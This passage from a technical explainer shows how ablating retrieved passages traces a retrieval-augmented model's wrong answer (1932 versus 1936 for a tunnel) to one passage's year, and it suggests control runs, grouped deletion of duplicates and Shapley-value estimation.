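| Delete B | −3.0 | 1932 |
| Delete A | 3.4 | 1936 |
| Delete both | 0 | Neither |
| Replace B's year with "spring" | −1.2 | 1932 |

Deleting passage B corrects the answer, and B produces the error even without passage A. With neither passage, the model favors neither answer, so the error doesn't come from its memory. Replacing only the year in B also corrects the answer, which suggests that the year itself causes the error, not just that B draws attention away from A.

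Two more runs would strengthen the case in a real model. Deleting an unrelated passage of similar length would show whether any deletion disturbs the answer. Changing B's year to 1951 would show whether the model copies whatever year B gives. The engineer has to read the new answer in the second run, because the target score compares only 1936 with 1932 and would not reflect a switch to 1951.

**Repeated passages have to be removed together.** If the search system had returned a second copy of B, the target score would be 2.25 with both copies, 1.2 after deleting one and −3.0 after deleting both. The model would still answer 1936 after either single deletion, so the engineer would have to delete every passage that gives 1936 for the tunnel. When there are too many passages to group by hand, the engineer can estimate Shapley values by adding passages in random orders, as Wang and colleagues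 describe, and then delete the passages with high values as a group to see whether the answer changes.
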